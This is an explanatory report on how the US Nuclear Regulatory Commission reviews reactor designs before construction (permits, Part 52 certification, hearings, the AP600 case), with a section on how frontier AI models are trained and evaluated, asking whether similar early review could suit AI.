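# How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews reactor designs before construction, and whether its method suits frontier AI training

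## What the NRC reviews before a reactor is built

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors. A company needs its permission to build a commercial power reactor and to run one. Long before construction, NRC staff examine the reactor's drawings, calculations and test results, and they encourage designers to share parts of that work years before applying for a license. Several proposals would have governments deal with artificial intelligence companies in a similar way, while a new model is still in training.

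### The agency and who pays for it

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the two jobs in 1974 and gave regulation to the new NRC. *A Sustainable Nuclear Future Requires Transparent Regulation*, by former NRC chairman Hanson (2025), credits this history with much of the public's trust in American reactors. A Commission of up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, leads the NRC. The agency's staff of engineers, scientists and lawyers carries out the reviews. The staff can grant some approvals alone, while others need a Commission vote and generally bind the agency more firmly.

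The companies that the NRC regulates pay for most of this work. By law, the agency must recover nearly all of its budget through fees, except for certain activities that Congress has excluded. In the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the total budget is $971.5 million, of which fees cover $818.8 million. Most of the fee money comes from existing license holders, who pay about $5.6 million a year for each operating power reactor. Another $188.2 million comes from charges for specific work, such as reviewing an application.

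A designer pays those charges at a standard rate of $337 per hour of staff time. Developers of advanced reactors (newer designs, often cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal) can qualify for a rate of $154, even before they apply. In 2026 the agency also put fixed caps on many of these bills. The first introductory meeting is free, but the NRC tells applicants that it must start charging once the discussion becomes technical or they ask for feedback.

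### What "adequate protection" asks of an applicant

The NRC's legal standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. Both halves of the phrase come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which governs all civilian reactor licensing but defines neither. *Expectations for New Reactor Reviews* (Brown, 2018), a memo to NRC staff from the director of its Office of New Reactors, explains how to interpret the standard. It does not require eliminating all risk. Reasonable assurance means confidence based on a reasonable review, and adequate protection concerns radiation rather than every harm a power plant might cause. Courts have agreed that the Act does not require zero risk, and have left the Commission wide discretion to decide how much protection is enough.

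The phrase alone is too loose to give a designer much guidance, but in practice the NRC's detailed regulations specify what it requires. Brown told his staff that complying with the applicable regulations is normally enough for an application. He allowed for exceptions, mainly new designs with features that the rules did not anticipate, but added that novelty alone did not justify extra requirements. Reviewers would have to show that failure was more likely or that its consequences would be worse. He also told them to look hardest where a design comes close to a regulatory limit, and to spend less time where it stays well within one.

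This arrangement relies heavily on the NRC's rules, which developed around one technology. Every commercial nuclear power plant now running in the US uses light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (Lutz and White, 2024), a guide from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favors advanced reactors, describes how the licensing system adapted to large plants of this type over half a century. For a reactor that uses helium or molten salt instead, the designer and the NRC staff may first have to work out which rules apply and what would count as meeting them. Much of their early contact is about these questions.

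The applicant bears the burden of proving that a reactor is safe. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Atomic Energy Act to require that regulators make a positive finding of adequate protection before a reactor operates. The same decision let regulators permit construction on a more general finding that a plant of the proposed type could be built and run safely. The license holder remains primarily responsible for the plant's safety after approval, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

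### What a reactor's safety depends on

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, usually of uranium. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Safety depends on three tasks.

The first is to control this chain reaction, which means holding it steady and being able to stop it. Most reactors do this with rods of neutron-absorbing material that operators or automatic systems slide into the core.

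The second is to remove heat, which the fuel keeps producing after the reaction stops because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. This heat is at first about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power, and a day later it is still a little under 1 percent, which in a large plant is many megawatts. If nothing carries it away, the fuel can overheat and melt.

The third is to contain the radioactive material. In a typical light-water plant, the fuel pellets sit inside sealed metal tubes, the tubes inside a thick steel vessel, and the vessel inside a strong building, so a leak has to get through several barriers to reach anyone.

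Hanson notes that every design involves trade-offs among these tasks. Helium, for example, carries heat less well than water, so designers of gas-cooled reactors tend to spread the power through a larger core and seal the fuel in tiny coated particles that can survive very high temperatures. Whatever the design, Hanson writes, the NRC has historically asked what could go wrong, what would prevent it or limit the damage, and what methods, data and models support the designer's answers.

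A designer can answer much of this before building the reactor. Physicists can calculate how neutrons will multiply in a core of a given shape and composition. Engineers can calculate how heat will flow out of the core and how much stress a steel vessel will bear. They can check these calculations with experiments, such as putting a sample of new fuel in an existing research reactor or building a test rig that uses electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. If a reactor differs significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, NRC rules require its designer to demonstrate its safety features through analysis, test programs, operating experience or some combination. Where these would not be enough, Lutz and White explain, the designer can build a prototype, and the NRC may impose extra conditions on its site, equipment or operation during testing. In October 2026 the NRC added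 another route, which lets applicants draw on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

The NRC can review a reactor for construction before its design is final. Long Mott Energy, for example, wants to build four gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors in Calhoun County, Texas, to supply electricity and steam to a Dow chemical site. In the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), completed in October, the staff found reasonable assurance, based on the preliminary design, that the final design would meet its safety basis with adequate margin. They recommended that the Commission make the safety findings needed for construction. The evaluation does not establish that the plant is safe to run, and Long Mott would need a separate license to operate it.

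### The documents and decisions, in order

According to the NRC's *Pre-application Process*, a guide for prospective applicants, a reactor designer can start by sending a voluntary letter of intent to tell the agency that an application is coming. The designer then draws up a regulatory engagement plan, a schedule of the meetings and documents it intends to bring to the NRC before applying, and presents the project at a public kickoff meeting. Everything from then until the formal application is called pre-application engagement.

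Most of that engagement runs through three channels:

- A white paper sets out an idea or a difficulty, and NRC staff respond with feedback but no binding approval.
- A topical report deals with a single safety question, and the staff review and approve it so that later applications can cite the result. One common subject is a reactor's principal design criteria, the basic safety requirements that the particular design must meet.
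- A readiness assessment is a check of the draft application for gaps. Lutz and White put the best time for it at about six months before filing.

Next the company must choose a set of rules to apply under. Under Part 50, the oldest, it first seeks a construction permit, for which a preliminary design is enough, and later an operating license. Under Part 52 it can instead seek a combined license to build and run the plant, but it must submit all the required information at the start. Part 50 lets the company keep changing the design during construction, at the risk that the NRC will not accept the result. Part 52 offers more certainty because more is settled in advance, but the company may need permission for changes.

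Part 52 also lets a designer seek approval without a site or customer. The Commission can grant a design certification, which approves a complete standard design by regulation. The staff can grant a standard design approval, which is less binding and covers a final design or a major portion of one. Part 53, a newer set of rules meant for any reactor technology, took effect in April 2026. It relies heavily on estimates of how likely each kind of accident is and how much harm it would do.

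The NRC staff first check that an application is complete enough to review. The main part is a safety analysis report, in which the applicant describes the plant and analyzes possible accidents. The staff question the applicant in writing, or audit calculations and records that are not part of the application, and then publish their findings in a safety evaluation. They also review the plant's environmental effects and the applicant's finances.

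The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts established by Congress, then reviews the staff's safety findings. The Commission appoints the members, who report to it directly and independently of the staff. Most of their meetings are open to the public. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page, a presidential order of May 2025 cut the committee's functions to the minimum required by law and directed it to concentrate on what is unique, novel or noteworthy. The committee reviewed Long Mott under these limits. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to write the narrower role into its regulations (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections.

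There are also two kinds of hearing. The Commission must hold a hearing on every construction permit and combined license, even if nobody objects. It has moved these mandatory hearings largely onto paper and gave itself more latitude in the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). A contested hearing takes place when a member of the public, a state or another party raises a specific objection that a panel of judges accepts for argument. Contested hearings used to be held after the staff finished its review, but they will run alongside it under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

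The Commission then votes on the license. Under Part 52, the company must still show that the finished plant matches its approved design, through a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Under Part 50, the company later submits its final design and applies for an operating license.

### How a frontier AI model is made

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability. Most are neural networks trained largely on text, and their behavior depends on a vast number of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are set automatically during a training run, a computation that usually lasts months, and the model's abilities develop during the run.

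Before training a model, the developer decides how large it will be, what data it will learn from and how much computing power to use. Engineers train much smaller models to compare options and forecast how the large one will perform. They can often forecast its average error at predicting text quite accurately, but it is much harder to forecast whether it will be able to do a particular task, such as finding a flaw in software.

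The next stage is pre-training, in which the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This can take weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips. Engineers save intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, partly so they can resume training after a breakdown. Each checkpoint is also a working model that people can test while training continues.

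Pre-training alone produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train the model on examples of good answers, then have it attempt many tasks, such as writing code or solving math problems, and reinforce whatever earns a high score. Post-training can add a good deal of ability, and it also shapes the model's conduct, including which requests it refuses.

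Developers learn about their models largely through evaluations. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and other evaluations test how it tends to behave. Developers can run these on any checkpoint, but a poor score early in training is weak evidence because later training may bring out an ability that the test missed.

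A company's own staff often use a model before the public can, to write code or to help with research on the next model. This internal use matters for oversight because the model is already doing real work, with whatever access the company has given it. Release is the last stage. The company can later restrict or withdraw a model it offers as an online service, but it cannot take back weights it has published for anyone to download. Either way, the developer may continue post-training and release further versions of the same model.

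A developer can show a regulator its plan before a training run, checkpoints and test results during the run, and a nearly finished model before release. Could a regulator usefully review an AI model at these stages, as the NRC reviews a reactor before it is finished?

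## From unfinished designs to early approval, 1954 to 1989

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set up the two-step licensing that Part 50 still offers, with a construction permit first and an operating license later. Nearly every commercial reactor now operating in the US went through it. By the 1980s the NRC wanted an alternative, because serious safety questions often came up after a company had spent most of the money.

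### A permit that approved no design

A company started by filing a preliminary safety analysis report. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, a background paper, the staff reviewed this report and the ACRS gave its own advice. A licensing board of one lawyer and two technical experts then held a public hearing, which opponents could join as full parties. Once it had its construction permit, the company finished the design while building the plant. It later filed a final safety analysis report, and the staff and the ACRS reviewed the plant again. A second hearing took place only if someone with an interest in the outcome asked for one.

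Under 10 CFR 50.35, the regulation behind the first step, an applicant can leave parts of the design unfinished. The NRC must find that the applicant has described the main features of the design, that the missing details can reasonably come later, and that a research program exists for any safety feature that still needs one. It must also have reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve the open safety questions by the planned completion date, and that the plant can run at the proposed site without undue risk.

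Under the same regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, a permit authorizes construction but is not approval of "the safety of any design feature" unless the applicant requests that approval and the NRC writes it into the permit. A company that wanted to keep changing its design had little reason to request it. The rule has lasted, and Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations repeats it almost word for word in *Finality of construction permits*.

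There was a serious argument for issuing permits before designs were finished. In 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a general safety finding at the permit stage for a breeder reactor, a type that makes new fuel as it runs, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. Three labor unions had objected to the permit. The Court reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast, and that engineers might solve a seemingly insuperable problem "perhaps in the very process of construction itself." If regulators had required a final design first, they might have locked in equipment that was out of date by the time the plant opened. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side rather than the public's.

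Two decades later, NRC managers found that they could not say exactly what a permit holder had promised to build. The question became pressing at Bailly, a plant in Indiana whose owner wanted to use shorter foundation pilings than it had planned. In December 1979 the Commission asked its staff to clarify which changes a company could make without telling the agency or seeking its approval. Shapar and Denton (1980) replied for the legal and reactor regulation offices in *Response to Staff Requirements Memorandum (Affirmation Session 79-40)*. They wrote that some companies reported changes in formal letters, some in conversation, and some only in the final report. The staff sometimes wrote a full evaluation in response and sometimes just noted the change for later.

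In theory, a permit bound its holder to the plant's "principal architectural and engineering criteria," but nobody had defined the phrase. In 1969 regulators proposed a definition that covered the essential elements of the core, the control room, the cooling systems and much else. They dropped it after most commenters objected that it would force companies to finish their designs before construction or repeatedly seek amendments. NRC staff tried again in a 1977 study and expected to end up with more than 700 criteria. The NRC took no formal action on the study, partly because the staff felt the existing system was workable.

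Shapar and Denton no longer thought so. NRC inspectors had no clear basis for enforcing a permit, and the staff had no clear basis for deciding when a change required an amendment. The system was also unfair to opponents. They had to contest every detail at the first hearing to hold the company to it, and the company and the staff then agreed on changes without them. One option Shapar and Denton put to the Commission was to require an essentially final design before construction.

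Another proposal in the NRC's files kept the preliminary design but added checkpoints during construction, instead of leaving all reviews for the end. Under a conditional permit, if a doubtful feature would be very hard to correct later, regulators would review it before the company committed money to it.

### Three Mile Island and a finished plant that could not run

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the NRC issued no new operating licenses for about a year. It also wrote new requirements, some of which applied to plants already under construction.

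Two investigations of the Three Mile Island accident also criticized the licensing process. The Kemeny Commission, appointed by President Carter, called for "early and meaningful resolution of safety issues before major financial commitments" in construction. It also recommended a single combined hearing when a company's plans were complete enough. The Rogovin Report, which the NRC had commissioned, favored one-stage licensing and more standardized plants.

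The accident also led to a ruling that made late design changes riskier. The NRC had let the owner of Three Mile Island vent radioactive gas from the damaged plant without first holding a hearing that nearby residents had requested. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Act required the NRC to hold a hearing, if someone requested one, before amending any construction permit or operating license. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) predicted that this would worsen the existing "licensing logjam." A design change during construction could now lead to a new hearing if it counted as an amendment, and the NRC still had no clear test for which changes did.

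The two-step process could leave a safety question unresolved during construction, as it did at Seabrook, on the coast of New Hampshire. Seabrook's owners received construction permits for two reactors in 1976. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require detailed emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a plant, which at Seabrook included crowded summer beaches and several towns in Massachusetts. Opponents argued that nobody could evacuate the area in time and asked the NRC to hold a hearing on revoking the permit. The NRC refused, leaving the question of evacuation for the operating license. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 1982, ruling that the owners had not violated the permit and that construction itself did not endanger anyone, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. NRC* (1982).

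The owners finished the first reactor in 1986. Massachusetts then refused to take part in emergency planning, and the NRC changed its rules to let it accept a plan prepared by the company instead. The lead owner went bankrupt in 1988. The NRC granted a full-power license in March 1990, nearly 14 years after the permits. The single reactor had cost about $6.5 billion, compared with an original estimate of under $1 billion for two.

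Most of that overrun came before 1986 and had other causes, including high interest rates and a shortage of cash that slowed construction, so licensing reform would not have prevented all of it. But the evacuation dispute kept a finished plant from selling power for more than three years while interest accrued on its debt. The dispute also went badly for the opponents, who could not get a decision on evacuation while the project was still cheap to abandon.

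Late changes also left the country with a collection of unique plants. In *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit described companies' earlier "design-as-you-go" approach, which the NRC matched by regulating as it went. The court cited a 1981 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. The study found that companies had custom-designed essentially every reactor, which made it harder to verify each one and to apply safety lessons from one plant to the next.

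### The invitation to talk early

The NRC's first response was a July 1986 policy statement on advanced reactors, aimed at designers who had not yet submitted an application. The agency wanted the "earliest possible interaction" with designers and other government bodies, and it promised timely comments on what a new design would mean for safety and regulation. It also listed the characteristics it hoped to see, so that designers would know them before they settled on a concept.

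The statement has changed little since. A 1994 revision dealt with metric units. The NRC's *Policy Statement on the Regulation of Advanced Reactors* (2008) kept the invitation and asked designers to consider security and emergency preparedness early as well. It is a policy statement rather than a rule, so designers don't have to accept the invitation. Guidance from 1988, summarized in the NRC's *New Nuclear Plant Designs*, called for the early talks to identify unusual features, new methods of proving safety, research still needed, and policy questions that only the Commission could decide.

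The Department of Energy soon took up the offer with two concepts. One was the Power Reactor Innovative Small Module, or PRISM, a plant of nine small reactors cooled by liquid sodium, each in its own underground silo. If something went wrong, physical effects were supposed to shut the reactors down and carry away their heat without pumps or operator action.

The NRC staff published its final report, *Preapplication Safety Evaluation Report for the Power Reactor Innovative Small Module (PRISM)*, in 1994. The staff applied existing rules to the sodium-cooled reactor where they could, added criteria where those rules did not fit, and aimed for protection at least equal to that of the newest light-water designs. The report identified the main safety issues, offered guidance on licensing criteria, and judged whether the planned research was adequate. The staff found "no obvious impediments" to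 licensing PRISM but did not approve the design, because they had reviewed only a conceptual design.

The second concept was the modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactor (MHTGR), a planned plant with four helium-cooled reactors. In a 1989 draft report, the NRC staff proposed criteria for judging the design and said, where they could, whether it was likely to meet them. The hardest question was containment, because the designers wanted to rely mainly on the fuel particles' coatings instead of a strong, leak-tight building.

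In 1993 the Commission agreed to judge containment in advanced reactors by how well it performed, rather than require a particular kind of structure. This gave the designers an answer on the principle years before they would have had to apply. Fuel tests still had to establish whether the coatings would hold in an accident.

These reviews gave designers a list of what they still had to prove, but no protection if the NRC later changed its mind. GAIN, a Department of Energy program that helps reactor developers, explains in its *Frequently Asked Regulatory Questions* that even firm staff findings made before an application do not bind the Commission, and that opponents can still challenge them at a hearing. The NRC was also concerned that the documents behind the PRISM report would make it hard to meet the policy's goal of public disclosure, which the Department of Energy acknowledged in a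 letter of May 1993.

Neither concept reached a formal application before federal funding ended in the mid-1990s, so it is impossible to know whether the early reviews would have made licensing quicker.

### Why the NRC wrote Part 52

The second response, Part 52, offered decisions that would bind the agency. The NRC had asked Congress for licensing reform for more than a decade without success. While answering lawmakers' questions about why it needed a new law, it came to believe it could do much of what it wanted under existing law. It announced its plan in 1987, proposed a rule in 1988 and adopted the final version in April 1989.

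The agency wanted companies to build standard designs, so that experience at one plant would carry over to others. It also wanted to "resolve safety and environmental issues before plants are built, rather than after." Part 52 therefore provided for design certifications, combined licenses, and permits that approve a site before anyone has chosen a reactor for it.

Companies, states, federal agencies and citizens' groups sent the NRC more than 70 sets of comments. Some asked it to solve the nuclear waste problem first or to rewrite its hearing procedures, and the agency complained that people had urged it "to do everything before it did anything." It also denied trying to rescue the industry, and said the industry's future depended on economics, politics and plant reliability as well as licensing.

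The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, raised a more pointed objection. The NRC expected to require prototype tests before certifying designs as unfamiliar as PRISM and the MHTGR. The group argued that companies would avoid this expense by seeking approval for familiar designs, so early approval would discourage safer reactors. It wanted the NRC to certify only advanced designs. The NRC opened certification to both familiar and advanced designs, replying that existing light-water designs already offered a high degree of protection and that companies could share the cost of a prototype and sell its power.

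### The dispute over the last hearing

The deepest disagreement was about what the public could still challenge once a plant was ready to run. Some in the industry wanted no hearing at that point. Several citizens' groups wanted a hearing where opponents could raise any safety issue, including those the NRC had already considered.

The 1988 proposal would have allowed a hearing on significant new information showing that the site or design needed to change. The final rule allowed one only if opponents made an initial showing that the plant did not meet the acceptance criteria in its license. Anyone who thought the license itself was no longer adequate could petition the NRC to change it, but had no right to a hearing. Some saw this as an attempt to shut the public out. The NRC answered that people could still contest every issue, but would have to do so earlier.

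The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an antinuclear group, and others sued. In November 1990 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld most of Part 52, including the combined license, in *Nuclear Information and Resource Service v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1990). But it struck down the limits on the last hearing. The Act required the NRC to find, after construction, that a plant would operate as the law requires, and to offer a hearing before granting a license. The panel pointed out that construction takes years, during which scientists might learn more about earthquakes at the site, or a similar reactor might have an accident. No one could have raised such evidence at a hearing before construction.

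The full court reheard the case and reversed that part of the decision by six votes to four in July 1992. The majority found that the Act required a hearing but did not define its scope. The NRC could hear each issue once and then rely on the result, as the Supreme Court had allowed other agencies to do. New evidence could go through the petition process, and a court could step in if the NRC arbitrarily rejected a sound petition.

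Judge Patricia Wald, who had written the 1990 opinion, dissented. In her view, the majority had rejected a claim the challengers never made, since they wanted a hearing only on important new information rather than to reopen every issue. She quoted a hypothetical case from testimony to Congress in which the NRC certifies a design in 1991 and, ten years later, a company proposes to build it near Reno, Nevada. Residents ask for a hearing on the design and learn that the agency settled the matter long before they had any reason to take part. Several years into construction, new studies reveal a serious flaw. The residents still have no right to a hearing, because the company is building exactly what its license describes.

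Wald's example shows the main drawback of early approval. The majority's answer works only if the NRC takes petitions seriously and judges are willing to overrule the agency when it does not. Wald particularly doubted the second safeguard, because if the NRC denied a petition without a hearing, a court would have no record to examine.

She also objected that a change this large should come from Congress, and it soon did. The Energy Policy Act of October 1992 wrote the combined license into the Atomic Energy Act and adopted the NRC's narrow version of the last hearing. The U.S. Code's *Hearings and judicial review* requires the NRC to give notice at least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel. People whom the plant may affect then have 60 days to request a hearing on whether it meets its acceptance criteria. Part 53 has kept this limit on what the hearing can cover for new combined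 licenses, so a flaw that scientists discover during construction still does not, by itself, entitle anyone to a hearing.

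## How design certification works, and the first designs to pass, 1989 to 2006

Part 52 allows little opportunity to challenge a plant once a company has finished it, so the public depends heavily on how well the NRC examined the design years earlier. That examination ends when the Commission writes the approved design into federal regulations.

### What a designer must submit

Anyone may apply for a design certification. The current rules, *Standard Design Certifications* in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), cover modest changes to the light-water plants that were operating before April 1989, as well as more unusual designs. The unusual designs include reactors with "passive" safety features, which rely on natural forces such as gravity instead of pumps.

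Every applicant must submit an "essentially complete" design, which can leave out only the parts that depend on the site, such as the cooling water intake. The applicant provides a sample concept for those parts and specifies what the real version must do to work with the rest of the plant. The applicant also has to assume certain site conditions. Westinghouse designed the AP1000, a large reactor with passive safety features, for air temperatures up to 115°F, and a company with a hotter site would need an exemption.

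The design must be detailed enough for the Commission to reach a final conclusion on all safety questions. A builder should also be able to use it to write specifications for buying and installing equipment. This requires much more detail than the preliminary design that Part 50 accepts for a construction permit.

Much of the application is a safety analysis. The designer estimates how likely various accidents are and explains how the design uses lessons from existing plants, including Three Mile Island. The designer must also assume that the core has released radioactive material into the containment building, and show that a person at the plant's boundary would receive no more than 25 rem in any two hours, about 40 times the radiation an average American receives in a year from all sources. For water-cooled reactors, the designer compares the design with the guide that NRC reviewers use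 and justifies any differences.

### From application to regulation

The staff first checks that the application is complete, which took six months for the AP600, a smaller forerunner of the AP1000. Westinghouse applied in June 1992, and the NRC formally accepted the application at the end of December, according to the NRC's *AP600 Design Certification* (1999). The staff's questions, the safety evaluation and the ACRS review then proceed much as they do for a license, and the designer may revise the design during the review.

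After that, the NRC publishes a proposed regulation and invites public comment. Before adopting it, the Commission must find that the design complies with the law and that the designer is technically qualified. It must also find that the proposed inspections and tests would be enough to show that a finished plant matches the design. The certification then becomes an appendix to Part 52.

Few members of the public took part in the early cases. Part 52 originally let anyone request an informal hearing on a proposed certification, but nobody requested one for the AP600 or the System 80+, a large conventional reactor from Combustion Engineering. The NRC's *Standard Design Certification for the System 80+ Design* (1997) lists 20 comment letters, 18 of them from the industry. The AP600 drew one public comment, about nuclear power and waste in general. This supports Judge Wald's concern that people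 have little reason to object to a design before anyone proposes to build it near them. Under the current rules, the Commission decides whether to hold a hearing on a certification.

The AP1000 drew more pointed comments. Two private citizens sent letters, and one comment concerned whether strong sunlight could overheat the building that helps cool the reactor in an accident. The NRC answered in *AP1000 Design Certification* (2006) that the heat would raise the pressure inside by 0.75 pounds per square inch, within a margin of 1.2. Outsiders could evidently raise real engineering questions at this stage, but very few did.

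### What the certification fixes

A certified design has to be firm enough to rely on, but a builder will need to change some details. So the NRC divided the design information into two tiers, as industry representatives had proposed after Part 52 came out.

Tier 1 contains the main design commitments in fairly general terms, along with the most important assumptions about the site. These commitments last for the life of the plant. A company needs an exemption to depart from them, and the NRC must amend the regulation to change them for everyone.

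Tier 2 contains the detail, which the NRC approves as one sufficient way to meet the Tier 1 commitments, though there may be others. A company can change much of it without asking first if it evaluates the change, keeps a record and leaves Tier 1 intact. For some especially sensitive details, marked Tier 2*, the company must get approval first, although part of this restriction ends when the plant first reaches full power. If the tiers conflict, Tier 1 prevails under the Code of Federal Regulations.

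The tiers gave the NRC a workable way to determine which changes needed permission, a question managers could not answer at Bailly.

Tier 1 also contains the ITAAC, which are checks on the finished plant. Each pairs a design commitment with a way to verify it and the result required to pass. For example, if the designer has promised that a tank will deliver water at a certain rate, the builder may have to release the water and measure the flow. The plant cannot operate until the Commission finds that it meets all the acceptance criteria.

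Even an "essentially complete" design left some details unfinished. Digital controls and control-room displays, for instance, were likely to be out of date before anyone built the plant. In these areas the NRC certified design acceptance criteria, the standards and methods that the designer must follow when completing the work. The license holder later shows that the finished details comply.

This avoided locking in old technology, which had also been an argument for issuing construction permits on preliminary designs. But it meant the NRC certified some parts of a design before seeing them. The more a designer used these criteria, the more of the old risk of late surprises remained.

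### When the NRC can reopen a settled question

In later licensing cases, the Commission must treat whatever it resolved in the certification as settled. It can change the certification itself only through a new regulation, with public comment, and only if the change does at least one of the following:

- makes the design comply with the regulations that applied when the NRC certified it
- is necessary for adequate protection of the public or for national security
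- reduces unnecessary regulation while maintaining protection
- supplies details that the design acceptance criteria left for later
- corrects significant errors
- substantially increases safety, reliability or security, at a justified cost
- makes plants more alike

The change normally applies to every plant that uses the design. To impose a new requirement on only one plant, the Commission must rely on one of the first two grounds in the list, find special circumstances, and consider whether they outweigh the loss of standardization.

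Under these rules, the NRC can always act to ensure adequate protection, so it never has to tolerate a serious danger. The rules do make it harder to require smaller improvements, whose benefits must justify their cost.

The System 80+ case involved a major dispute over which issues certification settles. Combustion Engineering and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued that the NRC's proposed protection against reopening issues was too narrow. The Commission largely agreed, and decided that certification settled the issues people had raised and those they could have raised. Otherwise, it reasoned, an opponent could always argue at a later hearing that the plant needed some additional or different feature. But the Commission refused to stop opponents from arguing in a licensing case that a company had changed Tier 2 details without following the proper procedure.

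The Commission's reasoning makes sense for a company about to spend billions of dollars, but it also means an issue nobody thought to raise can count as settled. Outsiders submitted so few comments that finding such issues fell mainly to the NRC staff and the ACRS.

### How long a certification lasts

A certification originally lasted 15 years. The NRC chose this period in 1989 so that plants could build up operating experience before the designer had to seek renewal. The period proved too short because companies did not build the plants in time. The NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) extended the term to 40 years for both existing and new certifications. The agency estimated that this would save companies and the government about $56.7 million, mainly by avoiding renewals with little new operating experience to review.

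The longer term removes a regular occasion to review old designs. The NRC argued that safety would not suffer, because it could still reopen a certification on the usual grounds. Renewal was already a limited review, because the Commission generally judges a design by the regulations in force at its first certification and can add requirements only on grounds similar to those for reopening.

Each renewal can now last between 10 and 40 years. For example, the NRC updated and renewed the AP1000 certification in October 2026, extending it through 2066 (gHale, 2026, *Reactor Design Certification Updated by NRC*). The rules may soon change again, since the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in mid-2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

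### A quicker approval with less protection

A designer who does not need the full protection of a certification can seek a standard design approval from the NRC staff. The ACRS reviews the design's safety, but the Commission does not have to write a regulation.

A standard design approval binds fewer people than a certification does. Under the eCFR's *Finality of standard design approvals; information requests*, the staff and the ACRS must rely on the approval when they review a license application that uses the design, unless significant new information substantially affects the earlier decision or there is other good cause. The approval does not bind the Commission or the judges at a hearing, so opponents can still contest the design there.

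A design approval is also shorter-lived. As of February 2026, it lasted 15 years and the holder could not renew it, according to CustomsMobile's *Duration of design approval*, a copy of the regulation. A license application that the NRC accepts before the approval expires can still rely on it.

An approval suits a designer who wants a firm answer from the staff before committing to a final product, or whose first customer is ready to apply. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2019) quotes NRC guidance that recommends using an approval alongside early talks on a conceptual or preliminary design. Certification better suits a company that expects to sell many identical plants and wants to avoid defending the same design at each site.

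### What counts as proof of a new safety feature

An NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.43(e), requires designers to demonstrate unfamiliar safety features (*Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, eCFR). It covers passive features even in a light-water reactor, and it gives designers two options.

Under the usual option, the designer demonstrates each feature through analysis, tests or operating experience. The designer must also show that the features do not interfere with one another unacceptably. There must be enough data to check the computer programs used in the safety analysis across normal operation, disturbances and a range of accidents.

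This last requirement matters because nobody can safely stage a severe accident in a full-size reactor. Applicants usually rely on computer predictions to show that a design is safe, so the NRC needs evidence that the programs are accurate under the conditions they simulate.

The other option is to build and test a prototype similar to the standard plant in all features and size. This is much more expensive, and the AP600 and AP1000 both passed without one.

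In October 2026, the NRC added a route for designs already authorized as government demonstration reactors, in paragraph 50.43(f) of the same rule. An applicant must explain how the earlier authorization satisfies the NRC's rules and account for any changes in the design, the site or the hazards. The agency received 136 comments on the proposal, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), and the new paragraph was due to take effect in late November. How much the route saves will depend on how closely a commercial plant resembles the demonstration reactor.

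### A worked example: emergency cooling in the AP600

If a pipe breaks in a conventional light-water reactor, pumps force water into the core to keep it from melting. The pumps need electricity, so the plant has diesel generators in case the grid fails. Westinghouse claimed that the AP600 could keep its core from melting without either the pumps or the generators.

The design placed tanks of cold water above the core. After a break, valves would open and gravity would drain the water into the reactor. Other valves would release steam in stages, lowering the pressure until water could flow in from a much larger tank. Air and water would cool the outside of the steel containment vessel, so steam would condense on the inside and run back down for reuse.

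Gravity pushes water far more weakly than a pump does, so the water might arrive too slowly if the pressure in the reactor stayed slightly too high or a pipe resisted the flow slightly more than expected.

Westinghouse tested individual components, including the gravity-drained tanks and the valves in the injection lines. It then simulated accidents in scaled-down, electrically heated models of the whole system in Italy and at Oregon State University. The NRC ran its own tests in Oregon and at a Japanese laboratory so that it did not have to rely entirely on the designer's data. Westinghouse and the NRC used the results to check the computer programs that predicted how the full-size plant would behave.

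Some uncertainty about the passive systems remained after the tests, and the NRC found that this made the ordinary powered pumps more important as a backup, even though the safety analysis did not rely on them. Westinghouse wrote rules for keeping this backup equipment available, and the NRC made them binding by including them in Tier 2. The certification also required special tests on the first plant, or the first three plants. Owners of later plants would have to repeat these tests or show that the earlier results applied to their plants.

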